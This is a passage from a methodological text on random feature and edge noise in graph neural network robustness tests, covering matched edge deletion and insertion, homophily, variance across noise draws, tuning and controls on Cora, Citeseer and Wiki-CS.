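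Even matching the correlation would not make the tests equally hard for a GCN. One averaging step removes almost three times as much noise on Wiki-CS as on Cora because Wiki-CS articles have more neighbours. Any model that averages over neighbours should therefore lose less accuracy on Wiki-CS at nominally the same noise level, so a smaller loss there is not evidence that the model handles decimal features better than binary ones.

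## Deleting and inserting edges at matched counts

The features of Cora, Citeseer and Wiki-CS need different kinds of noise, but all three adjacency matrices consist of zeros and ones, so Zhou and colleagues damaged the edges of each graph in the same way. They deleted some edges at random, then inserted random false ones until the graph had as many edges as before. Because the total stays the same, a fall in accuracy can't come simply from the graph having become sparser or denser. Other properties of the graph still change, however, and the percentages in the procedure are easy to misread.

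### The procedure

The procedure works on a list in which every pair of connected nodes appears once.

```
E  = all pairs (i, j) with i < j and A[i, j] = 1
k  = round(0.125 × size of E)
D  = k random pairs from E, without repeats
F  = empty set
while F has fewer than k pairs:
    pick two nodes i and j at random
    pair = (min(i, j), max(i, j))
    if i ≠ j and pair is not in E: add pair to F
E′ = (E without D) together with F
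A′ = all zeros; for every (i, j) in E′: A′[i, j] = A′[j, i] = 1
```

The condition i < j includes each undirected edge once and excludes self-loops. The loop compares new pairs with E, the original list, so it can't reinsert an edge that the previous step deleted. F is a set, so drawing the same pair twice adds only one edge. The last line restores symmetry. The GCN's averaging weights then have to be computed from A′, because the degrees have changed.

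Rejecting unsuitable pairs takes almost no time because they are rare. Of the 3,665,278 possible pairs of papers in Cora, only about 0.15% are edges. Skipping the checks would lose about one of the intended false edges on Cora and roughly 90 of 27,015 on Wiki-CS.

A few quick tests catch most programming errors. A′ should be symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, its entries should sum to twice the original number of edges, and it should differ from A in exactly 4k entries.

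### What 25% means in edges

Zhou and colleagues describe a "25% noise ratio", produced by deleting 12.5% of the edges and then inserting 14.3%. The second percentage is larger because it is a share of the edges left after deletion. On Cora, deleting 12.5% of the 5,429 edges removes 679 and leaves 4,750. Inserting 14.3% of those 4,750 adds 679 and restores the original count. In general, after deleting a share δ of the edges, the experimenter has to insert δ/(1 − δ) of the remaining edges to restore the count. For δ = 0.125, this is 1/7, or 14.3%.

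The paper's wording, "14.3% of total links", could be read as a percentage of the original total. That would add 776 edges and bring the graph to 5,526, contradicting the stated aim of keeping the count unchanged. Even with the correct total, the rounded percentage leaves Wiki-CS with 27 edges too many. The pseudocode avoids both problems by deleting and inserting the same whole number of edges, k.

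| Graph | Edges | Deleted | Left | Inserted | False edges gained per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5,429 | 679 | 4,750 | 679 | 0.50 |
| Citeseer | 4,732 | 592 | 4,140 | 592 | 0.36 |
| Wiki-CS | 216,123 | 27,015 | 189,108 | 27,015 | 4.6 |

Anyone who loads Cora with 5,278 edges, the count without repeated links, will delete and insert 660.

The 25% counts both deletions and insertions: 679 of each make 1,358 changes, a quarter of Cora's 5,429 edges. Only the 679 inserted edges are false, which is 12.5% of the final graph. Someone who reads "25% noise" as "a quarter of the edges are wrong" will therefore think the test was twice as severe as it was. For a quarter of the edges to be false, the noise ratio has to be 50%. Zhou and colleagues used that ratio in a second experiment, in which they damaged either the features or the edges. If they kept the same recipe, they deleted 1,357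 of Cora's edges and inserted 1,357 false ones, a third of the 4,072 that remained.

Reporting the numbers of deletions and insertions separately is clearer. Bojchevski and colleagues similarly set separate limits for insertions and deletions in their proofs of robustness.

### Why one flip rate for the whole matrix fails

Flipping every entry of the adjacency matrix with the same small probability fails for the same reason it fails with word features. In the Cora-ML example by Bojchevski and colleagues, a flip rate of 1% adds about 28 random edges per node, or 78,961 in total.

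That total counts each edge twice, once in each direction. If the experimenter flips only the entries above the diagonal and mirrors the result, the graph gains about 39,400 undirected edges, and each node still gains 28 neighbours on average because every edge has two ends. The same 1% deletes only about 80 of the 7,981 true edges, so 83% of the edges in the noisy graph are false. Flipping both halves of the matrix independently and then adding every missing mirror entry creates about 78,400 false edges, or 56 per node.

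Lowering the rate doesn't help, because no single rate gives balanced deletions and insertions. Inserting 679 false edges into Cora requires a rate of about 0.0186%, which deletes one edge on average.

Using separate rates for ones and zeros, as in the scheme for word features, solves this but matches the number of deletions and insertions only on average. With a deletion rate of 12.5% and an insertion rate of 0.0186%, the total number of edges on Cora would vary between noise draws with a standard deviation of about 36. Deleting exactly k edges and inserting exactly k edges removes that variation.

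### Homophily after the noise

Most of the harm from false edges comes from joining papers on different topics. Let h be the homophily of the clean graph, q the share of edges in the noisy graph that are false, and r the chance that two randomly chosen nodes belong to the same class. Uniform deletion removes same-class and cross-class edges in proportion, so the surviving edges still have homophily h on average. They make up 1 − q of the noisy graph, and the inserted edges make up q, so the new homophily is

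h′ = (1 − q)h + qr.

The value of r follows from the class sizes. If class c has n_c of the N nodes, then r is the sum of n_c(n_c − 1) over all classes, divided by N(N − 1). Cora's seven classes have 818, 426, 418, 351, 298, 217 and 180 papers, which gives r ≈ 0.18. With equal classes it would be 0.14. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport*, list a homophily of 0.81 for Cora. With q = 0.125,

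h′ = 0.875 × 0.81 + 0.125 × 0.18 ≈ 0.73.

The deletions remove about 550 links between papers on the same topic, and the insertions add about 122 such links. The added links don't represent real citations, but they probably do little harm to a classifier. At a noise ratio of 50%, a quarter of the edges are false and homophily falls to about 0.65.

The formula also helps find bugs. Over repeated noise draws on Cora, h′ has a standard deviation of only about 0.003, so if the measured value differs from 0.73 by more than 0.01, the code probably deletes or inserts edges non-uniformly.

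The formula also shows that random insertion raises homophily, instead of lowering it, on graphs where h is smaller than r. Texas, a small graph of university web pages that Wang and colleagues also use, has five classes and a homophily of 0.11. With five classes, r can't be much below 0.2 whatever the class sizes, so a random edge in Texas is more likely to join two pages of the same class than a real link is. Random insertion therefore tests something different on Texas than on Cora.

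### Deletion only, insertion only and DICE

An experimenter could also use the same budget of 1,358 changes to delete edges only, to insert edges only, or to run DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), the label-based baseline described earlier. With 679 deletions and 679 insertions on Cora, DICE removes only same-class edges and adds only edges between classes, so homophily falls by the full 12.5 points, from 0.81 to about 0.69.

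| Changes to Cora | Edges afterwards | Mean degree | False share of edges | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,429 | 4.0 | 0% | 0.81 |
| Delete 1,358 at random | 4,071 | 3.0 | 0% | 0.81 |
| Delete 679 and insert 679 at random | 5,429 | 4.0 | 12.5% | 0.73 |
| DICE, 679 of each | 5,429 | 4.0 | 12.5% | 0.69 |
| Insert 1,358 at random | 6,787 | 5.0 | 20% | 0.68 |

Random insertion alone lowers homophily about as much as DICE does, without using any labels, because it puts the whole budget into false edges. The two resulting graphs are still not equally hard to learn from, because the insertion-only graph keeps every true edge and its nodes average over more neighbours, which also helps to cancel noise in the features.

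Deletion alone leaves homophily unchanged but gives nodes fewer neighbors to average over. When the mean degree is 3 instead of 4, one averaging step reduces independent feature noise by a factor of 2.0 instead of 2.2. Deletion should therefore be the mildest of these tests when the features are clean, and matter more when they are noisy too.

DICE uses labels, so it does not count as non-targeted poisoning, but it is still a useful comparison. The random procedure lowers homophily by q(h − r), which on Cora is 0.63 points for every point of false edges, whereas DICE lowers it by a full point. The random procedure would need a noise ratio of about 40%, instead of 25%, to reach DICE's homophily of 0.69.

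The version of DICE that Zügner and Günnemann used as a baseline makes each change a deletion or an insertion with equal probability, so the two counts match only approximately.

### Insertion and deletion in recent experiments

In *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding*, Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz (2022) tested random and optimised poisoning separately. Several more recent papers increase deletions and insertions separately rather than combining them.

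Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly added or removed 10%, 30% and 50% of the edges of Citeseer in *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning*. The table gives accuracies for three standard models. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP classifies each node from its own features, then averages the predictions over the graph.

| Model | Clean Citeseer | 50% of edges added | 50% of edges removed |
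|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.9% | 48.4% | 57.0% |
| GAT | 60.8% | 47.4% | 59.5% |
| APPNP | 62.1% | 35.6% | 57.2% |

All three models lost far more accuracy from added edges than from removed ones, as the homophily calculation predicts. The individual figures are imprecise. The GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 to 16 points across runs, and its clean accuracy is more than 11 points below the usual 70.3%. GAT's accuracy had a smaller standard deviation, 5 to 8 points, and also fell far more when edges were added.

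Yan and colleagues trained on the clean graph and changed the edges only for testing, so these are evasion results. A model that trains on the damaged graph can adapt to false edges, for example by relying less on the average over neighbours, but it also learns from corrupted examples. The gap between insertion and deletion could therefore be larger or smaller under poisoning.

They ran the same test on Cornell, another small graph of university web pages on which linked pages often belong to different classes. The GCN scored 28.9% on the clean graph, 28.6% with 50% more edges and 30.0% with 50% fewer. The model gained so little from the edges that neither change had much effect. A flat accuracy curve can therefore mean that a model isn't using the edges, which a reader who sees only the change in accuracy could mistake for robustness.

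Wang and colleagues raised the rate to 80% in tests of pretrained networks adapted to new tasks with only a few labels per class. With five labels per class on Cora, their own method scored 73.3% on the clean graph, 61.4% after 80% of the edges were deleted, and 49.1% after the same number were added. All the added edges joined nodes of different classes, as in the insertion half of DICE, which makes the test harsher than uniform insertion. Deletion can improve accuracy when most edges join nodes of different classes. On Wisconsin, a web-page graph with a homophily of 0.20, deleting 80% of the edges raised one competing method's accuracy from 38.4% to 47.4%.

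One result doesn't fit this pattern. In *Learning Graphs through Continuous Information Entropy Fields*, Cong, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed up to 60% of Cora's edges and averaged the results over ten random seeds. At 60%, their GCN scored 35.7% and their own model 58.0%. Removing every edge turns a GCN into a network that ignores edges, and a two-layer network of that kind reached 55.9% in the 2018 comparison described earlier. Lost edges alone are therefore unlikely to explain a GCN score 20 points lower. In describing the test, they don't specify whether they deleted the edges before training, and the timing might account for part of the difference.

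Random deletion can even help in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, classify random perturbations as "non-targeted" and include random edge dropping among the methods that make models slightly more robust. Edge dropping usually picks a new set of edges at each training step, so the model eventually trains on all of them, whereas poisoning removes the same edges permanently. Still, a test that only deletes a few edges at random is close to a technique practitioners use on purpose.

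### What happens to the degrees

Matched counts fix the graph's mean degree but not the degree of each node. Deletion takes edges from nodes in proportion to how many they have, so a paper with 100 neighbours loses 12.5 on average and a paper with 4 loses 0.5. Insertion picks both ends uniformly, so each Cora paper gains about 0.5 false edges regardless of its degree. A paper with d neighbours therefore ends up with 0.875d + 0.5 on average, so papers with fewer than four neighbours tend to gain edges and those with more than four tend to lose them.

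The noise is therefore very uneven. The next table shows the average number of false neighbours divided by the average number of all neighbours after the procedure.

| Neighbours before | False share on Cora | False share on Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 84% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 57% |
| 20 | 3% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% |

The effect is stronger on Wiki-CS because the number of insertions depends on the large total number of edges, and the procedure spreads them evenly over all articles. An article with a single link gains between four and five false ones. Average accuracy does not reveal this, so accuracy is worth reporting separately for nodes of low and high degree.

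Nodes with one neighbour are the most exposed. One in eight of them loses its only true edge. On Cora, about 7.6% of papers with one neighbour end up with none, and another 4.9% end up with only false neighbours. A GCN has to classify the isolated papers from their own words. For the others, it mixes those words with the words of unrelated papers, which may be worse. Papers that start with no neighbours, like some in Citeseer, can't lose an edge, but about 30% of them gain at least one false edge.

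The GCN's weights add to the imbalance because they are larger for edges between papers with few edges. A true edge often ends at a hub, since hubs have many edges, whereas a false edge usually ends at an ordinary paper. For example, consider a paper with two neighbours, one joined by a true edge and the other by a false one. If the true neighbour is a hub with 99 edges and the false neighbour has only two, the weighting formula in the first section gives the true edge a weight of 1/√(3 × 100), or about 0.06, and the false edge a weight of 1/3, nearly six times as much. On a graph with hubs, false edges that make up 12.5% of all edges can therefore carry considerably more than 12.5% of the weight.

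This distribution may also favour the method Zhou and colleagues were testing. Their denoiser weights errors in a node's connections by its degree, which pushes the remaining errors towards nodes with few neighbours. Uniform insertion makes the neighbourhoods of those same nodes the least reliable. Random noise that placed many false edges at the hubs would be a harder test of this weighting.

Matched counts don't preserve local clustering either. When one paper cites another, both often cite a third, which forms a triangle. A triangle survives deletion only if all three of its edges do, which has a probability of 0.875³, or 67%. Random insertion creates hardly any new triangles in a graph as sparse as Cora. A defence that removes edges whose endpoints share no neighbour will therefore find most of the false edges easily, though it will also remove some true ones.

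### Swapping edges in pairs

Degree-preserving swaps leave every node's degree unchanged. The experimenter picks two edges, a–b and c–d, and replaces them with a–d and c–b. Each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another. If the two edges share a node, or if either new edge already exists, the experimenter draws a different pair.

To match the 2021 noise level on Cora, one would choose 680 distinct edges at random, group them into 340 pairs and swap each pair. Choosing all the edges in advance prevents a later swap from undoing an earlier one. The homophily formula still applies, but r becomes the chance that two random edge ends lie in the same class, which gives more weight to classes whose papers have many edges.

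Swaps make the expected share of false neighbours 12.5% at every degree, so a hub with 100 neighbours receives about 12 false ones instead of having a 50% chance of receiving one. No node becomes isolated. A paper with one neighbour still has a one in eight chance of losing it, but always receives a false neighbour in exchange. Swaps therefore do less damage than uniform insertion to poorly connected nodes as a group, but they leave more one-neighbour papers with only false information (12.5% instead of 4.9%).

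Very small or dense graphs may have no valid swap. In the four-paper example from the first section, the only two edges that don't share a node are 1–2 and 3–4, and either way of exchanging their ends would duplicate an existing edge. This is rarely a problem on Cora. A less strict alternative is to delete edges as before, then choose the ends of the false edges by picking nodes with probability proportional to their original degree, which preserves each node's degree on average.

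The choice of procedure should depend on the error the test is meant to imitate. In the example by Zhou and colleagues, Covid patients concealed where they had been, which removes links without creating any, so deletion alone would represent that case best. A citation database that attaches references to the wrong papers produces errors closer to swaps. Uniform insertion suits links that arise by accident between arbitrary items. Running more than one procedure shows whether a defence works against only one pattern of damage.

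### Percentages of what?

Stating what a rate is a percentage of matters even more for insertions than for deletions. Cong and colleagues write that they add "a fraction" of the non-edges, at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. Cora has about 3.66 million non-edges, so adding 20% of them would create some 732,000 new edges, about 135 times the number in the original graph, and homophily would fall to almost exactly r. Since they also report that the models "degrade gracefully", they most likely drew the new edges from the non-edges but set their number as a percentage of the existing edges, which would mean adding 1,086 edges at the 20% rate.

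Software that stores each edge once in each direction creates further chances for error. Wang and colleagues, for example, multiply the number of directed entries by the noise ratio and append that many one-way entries, without adding the reverse of each. Cora has 10,556 directed entries in PyTorch Geometric, so a ratio of 0.8 adds 8,444. Each node receives on average as many false incoming links as it would from 4,222 undirected edges, so 80% is a fair description of the amount of noise. But the noisy graph is no longer symmetric, and the added entries affect 8,444 different pairs of papers. Someone who adds the same number of entries and then makes the matrix symmetric will insert twice as much noise.

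Their deletion procedure keeps the graph undirected, so deletion and insertion at the same ratio differ in more than whether they remove or add edges.

Deleting directed entries independently causes a less obvious problem. Suppose an experimenter removes 12.5% of Cora's 10,556 entries at random, adds the same number of random one-way entries, and then restores symmetry by adding every missing reverse entry. An edge disappears only if both of its entries were removed, which happens with a probability of 0.125², or 1.6%. The last step restores every edge that lost only one entry, and it turns each of the 1,320 new entries into a full edge. The resulting graph has about 6,515 edges instead of 5,278, and 20% of them are false instead of 12.5%. The experimenter would report matched deletion and insertion but would have run an insertion test with twice the intended number of false edges. Comparing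 the sum of the entries of A′ with that of A reveals the mistake.

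## Running the comparison: noise draws, tuning and controls

The feature and edge procedures each produce one damaged graph, but a robustness test needs several, along with repeated training runs and a set of baselines. How an experimenter organises the runs can change the conclusion as much as the choice of noise.

### The order of work

The experiment is a nested loop.

```
for each split:
    for each noise draw:
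        G′ = the clean graph with fresh noise
        for each model:
            choose its settings on the validation nodes
            for each training seed:
                train on G′ and record the accuracy on the test nodes
```

The split comes before the noise so that the test nodes stay the same across draws. Someone who first poisons Citeseer and then keeps only its largest connected component will test on different papers after every draw, because deleting edges cuts some papers off and adding edges attaches others.

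Within a draw, all models train on the same G′. The noise and the training also need separate random number generators, so that the experimenter can vary the training while holding the damaged graph fixed. Many scripts prevent this by setting one global seed at the start, which controls the noise, the initial weights and the dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

### Noise draws and training seeds

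Two runs at the same noise level can differ because training started from different weights or because the noise affected different papers and edges. The difference between noise draws can be large when there are few labels. At the 2021 noise level, the 140 labelled papers in Cora receive about 70 false-edge endpoints on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so one draw may give them 55 and another 85.

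If an experimenter poisons the graph once and trains on it with ten seeds, the standard deviation of the ten accuracies measures only how much training varies on that graph. Ninety more seeds would give a more precise mean for the same graph, but no information about other noise draws.

A two-level model separates the two sources. Let the accuracy in draw i with seed j be

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_ij,

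where μ is the mean accuracy at this noise level, a_i is the effect of the draw, with variance σ²_draw, and b_ij is the effect of the training seed, with variance σ²_seed. With D independent draws and S seeds for each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²_draw / D + σ²_seed / (D · S).

Using more seeds shrinks only the second term. The example below estimates both parts from invented accuracies, in per cent, for four draws with two seeds each.

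| Noise draw | GCN, first seed | GCN, second seed | GCN mean | Defence mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 1.9 |

For the GCN, the average variance within a draw is 0.54, so σ_seed is about 0.73 points. The variance of the four draw means is 3.99. This includes half the seed variance, because each mean averages two seeds, so σ²_draw is about 3.99 − 0.27 = 3.72 and σ_draw is about 1.9 points. (With few draws, the subtraction can give a negative number, which is then treated as zero.) The standard error of the overall mean, 54.1%, is √(3.99/4), or 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 if the eight runs were treated as independent.

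The same two variances show what other designs would achieve.

| Design | Training runs | Standard error of the mean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw, 10 seeds | 10 | 1.94 |
| 2 draws, 5 seeds each | 10 | 1.38 |
| 5 draws, 2 seeds each | 10 | 0.89 |
| 10 draws, 1 seed each | 10 | 0.65 |
| 10 draws, 10 seeds each | 100 | 0.61 |

In the first design, the experimenter would see a standard deviation of about 0.73 and calculate a standard error of 0.23, roughly an eighth of the true value. For a fixed number of runs, more draws always give a more precise mean. Two seeds per draw are still useful, because with only one the experimenter can't separate the two variances.

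The last column of the first table shows why all models should train on the same damaged graphs. The defence beats the GCN by 1.6 points on average. If the two models had trained on unrelated draws, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.3 points and the result would be inconclusive. Because the models share their draws, a hard draw lowers both accuracies and its effect cancels in the difference, so the standard error is only 0.17 points.

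Zhou and colleagues report means and standard deviations over ten runs. They perturbed the data in pre-processing but do not say whether they drew new noise for each run. The standard deviation of 0.94 points they report for a GCN on noisy Cora may therefore reflect variation in both the noise and the training, or in the training alone.

Random splits add a third source of variation. An experimenter can pair each new split with a new noise draw. The spread of the resulting means then includes variation from both, but it doesn't show which matters more.

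### Tuning on clean or poisoned data

Every model has settings that it doesn't learn in training, such as the learning rate, and experimenters choose them by accuracy on the validation nodes. In a poisoning test, they can do this on the clean graph or the poisoned one.

Tuning models on clean data shows how they perform under unexpected damage. It tends to put defences at a disadvantage, because the denoiser that performs best on clean data often does very little denoising.

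Tuning on the poisoned graph is closer to the situation of a practitioner who receives an already damaged dataset, with no clean copy but some trusted labels to tune against. It is the better default for non-targeted poisoning, provided the undefended baseline is tuned the same way. If the defence were tuned on poisoned data and the GCN on clean data, gains from the tuning would look like gains from the defence.

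Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, use clean tuning to compare seven attacks and a range of defences. They randomly assign 10% of the nodes to training, 10% to validation and 80% to testing, and repeat this to make five splits that all models share. On each split they select each model's settings by validation accuracy on the clean graph, then run the model three times with those settings. For poisoning, they retrain the model on the perturbed graph with the same settings. The poisoned graph still has a small influence on model selection, because they stop training when accuracy on the validation nodes no longer improves.

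Their attacks are targeted, unlike random noise. In each run they attack 50 correctly classified test nodes one at a time: the ten with the most neighbours, the ten with the fewest, the ten the model classifies most confidently, the ten it classifies least confidently, and ten chosen at random. Retraining separately for each target takes 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 retrainings for each combination of attack, budget, model and graph. In a random-noise test, one retraining covers all test nodes, so the same design needs only 15, which makes it practical to run several noise draws per split.

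Ngo and colleagues also compared tuned models with the fixed configurations common in earlier work. For one pairing of attack and model, the misclassification rate under poisoning differed by 15 points on average. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes more robust on Pubmed, so an untuned baseline can make a defence look better or worse than it is.

### What 125 extra settings give a defence

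In the 2021 experiment, Zhou and colleagues tried five learning rates and five values of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the plain GCN, or 25 combinations. For the denoising layers, they kept the best combination and tried five values for each of three more settings, adding 125 combinations. One of these settings controls how strongly the layers suppress rapid variation between neighbours, and the other two weight the constraints in the optimisation. The paper does not specify whether the validation data were clean or poisoned, but the natural reading is that the search used the same 25% noise as the test.

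Such a search gives the defence information about the noise, because the right amount of smoothing depends on how noisy the data are. Choosing the best of 125 settings at 25% noise adapts the denoiser to that level. The GCN has no comparable setting. It kept 16 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.5 throughout, although both affect how easily a network fits noise.

This is legitimate if the claim is that the method works well on a given noisy dataset when there are enough trusted labels to tune it. It doesn't support the broader claim that a trained configuration is robust to noise of unknown strength.

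A larger search is also more likely to pick a setting that scored well by chance. With 500 validation nodes and an accuracy near 60%, the sampling error of one validation score is about 2.2 points. If 125 equally good settings had independent errors, the best score would overstate the true accuracy by more than five points, and the best of 25 would overstate it by about four. The real inflation is much smaller because all settings are scored on the same validation nodes, so their errors are largely the same. Accuracy on separate test nodes is not inflated unless someone uses those nodes to choose the setting.

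Three checks would show how much the defence owes to its search:

- Tune on graphs with 10% noise, freeze the settings, then train and test on fresh graphs with 25% noise. Repeat with tuning at 50%. If the advantage over the GCN shrinks sharply, the defence depends on knowing the noise level.
- Tune on one draw at 25% and test on new draws at 25%. This removes any fit to the particular damage but leaves the knowledge of its level.
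- Give the GCN 125 extra combinations as well, for instance five values each of dropout, hidden units and training length.

The first check can also change the type of noise between tuning and testing, for example from word flips to swapped feature rows. The GCN should go through all the same checks as the defence, since its learning rate and weight decay may also suit one noise level better than another.

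### Controls

The accuracy of a defended model on poisoned data is hard to interpret without baselines. Comparing it with the accuracy of an undefended GCN on the clean graph shows how far it falls below normal performance, and a clean-graph accuracy far from published values points to faulty code. The accuracy of the same GCN on the poisoned graph shows how much remains without any defence.

Further controls separate the contributions of features and edges. In *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, Azizpour, Navarro and Segarra (2025) ran several of these controls while studying which features a graph network needs. They trained two-layer models on 70% of the nodes and averaged test accuracy over five runs, each with a new random split.

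| Model and input | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, real features and real graph | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| MLP, real features and no graph | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| GCN, pure Gaussian noise as features, real graph | 82.9% | 67.4% |
| GCN, real feature rows shuffled among all nodes, real graph | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| GCN, real features, random graph with as many edges | 37.0% | 35.1% |

The MLP's score measures how well the features predict the labels without the graph. Azizpour and colleagues trained it on clean features, but in a poisoning test it must train on the poisoned ones. If a defended GCN scores below an MLP trained that way, discarding the graph would have been a better defence. On Citeseer the clean MLP is only about four points behind the GCN, so a defence against false edges could do well there by learning to ignore all edges.

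In the random graph, the edges carry no information, but the model still averages over them. On Cora, this is far worse than ignoring the edges, as the MLP does. Accuracy is 37 points below the MLP's and not far above the 30% that a model would get by assigning every paper to the largest class. This control gives a rough floor for accuracy under edge noise at matched edge counts.

The random graph's density needs checking. Azizpour and colleagues list 10,556 edges for Cora, which counts each edge twice, once in each direction. If they drew that many undirected random edges, their random graph was twice as dense as the real one, which would make the control harsher.

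Pure-noise features show what a model can learn from the edges and labels alone. With these features, the GCN reached 82.9% on Cora. A network can do this by memorising the random features of the labelled papers.

How well this works depends on the share of papers with labels. When 70% of papers have labels, a paper with four neighbours has less than a 1% chance of having no labelled neighbour. Under the usual Cora split, with 5% labelled, that chance is about 81%. The 82.9% therefore can't be assumed to hold for the usual split, and experimenters need to run this control with their own labels. Doing so would also help show how much of the GCN's accuracy at 50% binary noise in Yang and colleagues' test could have come from citations and labels alone.

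Shuffling all the rows is the swap test from the section on feature noise, at a rate of 100%. Scores were lower than with pure noise on both graphs, which fits the earlier point that a misplaced text is evidence for a wrong topic.

When the test damages features and edges together, a control with pure-noise features on the poisoned graph is also useful. It shows how much the labels and the damaged edges can still contribute.

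### Severity curves

Results at a single noise level can mislead, because two models may rank in the opposite order at another level, or the level may be so high that all models have failed. A severity curve plots accuracy against several noise levels. Useful levels range from one that hardly changes the undefended GCN's accuracy to one that brings it close to the floor set by the controls.

In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use five non-zero levels for each kind of damage. They add Gaussian noise to each feature, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 times that feature's standard deviation in the training data. Noise then makes up about 1%, 6%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the variance, so the levels cover nearly the whole range. They also delete 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of edges at random, removing both directions of an edge together.

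They fix the noise seed for each combination of split and noise level, which makes the test repeatable and gives every model the same noise. But their five runs per model vary only the initial weights, so the reported spread leaves out the variation between noise draws. A bump in a curve may come from one unusually harmful draw at that level.

Curves are smoother when the noise is nested, meaning that each noise level includes the damage from the previous one. For edge deletion, one shuffles the edge list once and deletes the first 5%, then the first 10%, and so on. For binary flips, one draws a number between 0 and 1 for each entry once and flips the entries whose number is below the flip rate. For Gaussian noise, one multiplies the same random values by a larger factor at each level. Repeating the whole curve with several noise seeds shows the variation between draws.

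### What noise at inference can show about poisoning

Guo and colleagues compare twelve methods on 25 graph datasets, though no single test uses all of them. Besides noise, they examine shifts between training and test data, rare classes, differences between groups of nodes, and whether the edges that seem to explain a prediction actually affect it. No family of methods performed best overall. On a citation graph where the models trained on papers up to 2010 and classified papers from 2017 onwards, even the most stable method lost almost ten points.

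Experimenters should measure the accuracy gap between high-degree and low-degree nodes on the clean graph as well as the poisoned one, because the gap may have existed before poisoning. For example, the pretrained model GFT was 14.6 points more accurate on the best-connected fifth of Wiki-CS test nodes than on the least-connected fifth when the graph was still clean.

Guo and colleagues add the noise only after training, so their noise results come from evasion tests. These tests show which input a trained model relies on. For example, OFA, another pretrained model, lost accuracy under both kinds of damage, while many ordinary graph networks stayed fairly stable.

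The results of Guo and colleagues don't show how well a model learns from damaged data. As with the evasion results of Yan and colleagues, the loss under poisoning could be larger or smaller, and methods may rank differently. Guo and colleagues also only delete edges, so their results give no evidence about false edges.

DeepWalk and Node2vec are a partial exception. Both ignore features and represent each node by the random walks that pass through it, so these representations must be recomputed when the graph changes. The two methods lost 9.6 and 9.8 points on average with half the edges removed. Guo and colleagues presumably recomputed the representations on the damaged graph, which would make these two results closer to poisoning than the others.

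The severity scale transfers easily to a poisoning test, but poisoning requires new training at every level, whereas a frozen model can be evaluated at all five levels after a single training run. With five levels, ten draws and two seeds, a poisoning test takes 100 training runs per model and graph, before tuning.

### What to report

Missing details are common in this field. Ngo and colleagues reviewed the original evaluations of the attacks they tested and found results without standard deviations, unpublished splits, missing evaluation code and unclear tuning. Their own dataset table pairs the node counts of the full Cora and Citeseer graphs with the edge counts usually given for their largest components. Guo and colleagues use a version of Citeseer with 3,186 nodes instead of 3,327. For someone else to repeat a random poisoning test, a paper needs to state:

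- the source and version of each graph, with node and undirected edge counts measured on the matrix the model actually used;
- the split files, the number of labels per class, and whether the split changed between runs;
- the exact noise rule for features, including what its percentage refers to, the spread of the clean features or the number of ones before and after, and whether normalisation came first;
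- the numbers of edges deleted and inserted, how the procedure chose them, and the homophily before and after;
- whether the noise entered before training or only at prediction;
- the numbers of splits, noise draws and training seeds, with the spread between draws separate from the spread between seeds;
- the settings searched for every model, baselines included, the data and noise level used for the search, and the rule for stopping training;
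- the accuracy of each control on the same splits and draws, at every noise level;
- the code and the poisoned graphs themselves, because the same seed can produce different noise in another version of a library.

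## Reading the results: the 2021 experiment on Cora, Citeseer and Wiki-CS

Zhou and colleagues damaged the three graphs to test a denoising layer they call DoT, short for "double-term". With both kinds of noise present, DoT raised a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 34.2% to 48.2%, which they describe as an improvement of 41%, compared with 72.3% on the clean graph. The figures below come from the 2021 paper. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) published a journal version, *Graph Denoising with Framelet Regularizers*.

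### What the denoising layer does

DoT sits between the two graph convolutions. Its input is the matrix H of hidden features, which holds 16 numbers per node after the first convolution. From H it computes cleaned features U and a cleaned matrix of connections Z by minimising

‖νFU‖₁ + ‖Z‖₁ + λ₁‖E‖₂,₁ + (λ₂/2)‖U − H‖²,

under the conditions that U = ZU + E, that Z has zeros on its diagonal and that each row of Z sums to one. (Three of the four terms also weight each node by its degree.)

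The last term keeps U close to H. In the first term, F is the framelet transform, and ν limits the penalty to the rapidly varying patterns in U. Because the term adds up absolute values, minimising it subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient and sets small ones to zero. With a threshold of 1, for example, a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0 and a coefficient of 5 becomes 4. A squared penalty, like the one behind a GCN's averaging, would shrink both by the same proportion. The absolute-value penalty removes small fluctuations but keeps large differences, such as those between topics.

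The condition U = ZU + E cleans the edges by expressing each node's features as a weighted combination of other nodes' features. Z contains the weights, and E contains whatever the combination can't reproduce. The penalty on Z limits the number of connections. No term compares Z with the observed edges, so DoT infers the connections largely from the features.

Zhou and colleagues also tested feature cleaning and edge cleaning separately. Another variant, plain smoothing, blends each node's hidden features with the average of its neighbours' features, much like an extra step of GCN averaging.

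They solve the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. They stopped after ten rounds, although 30 to 40 are typical, so DoT might score higher with more computation. They also prove that the procedure converges if U stays bounded, but the U and Z it converges to can still differ from the clean features and edges.

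### What "up to 41%" means

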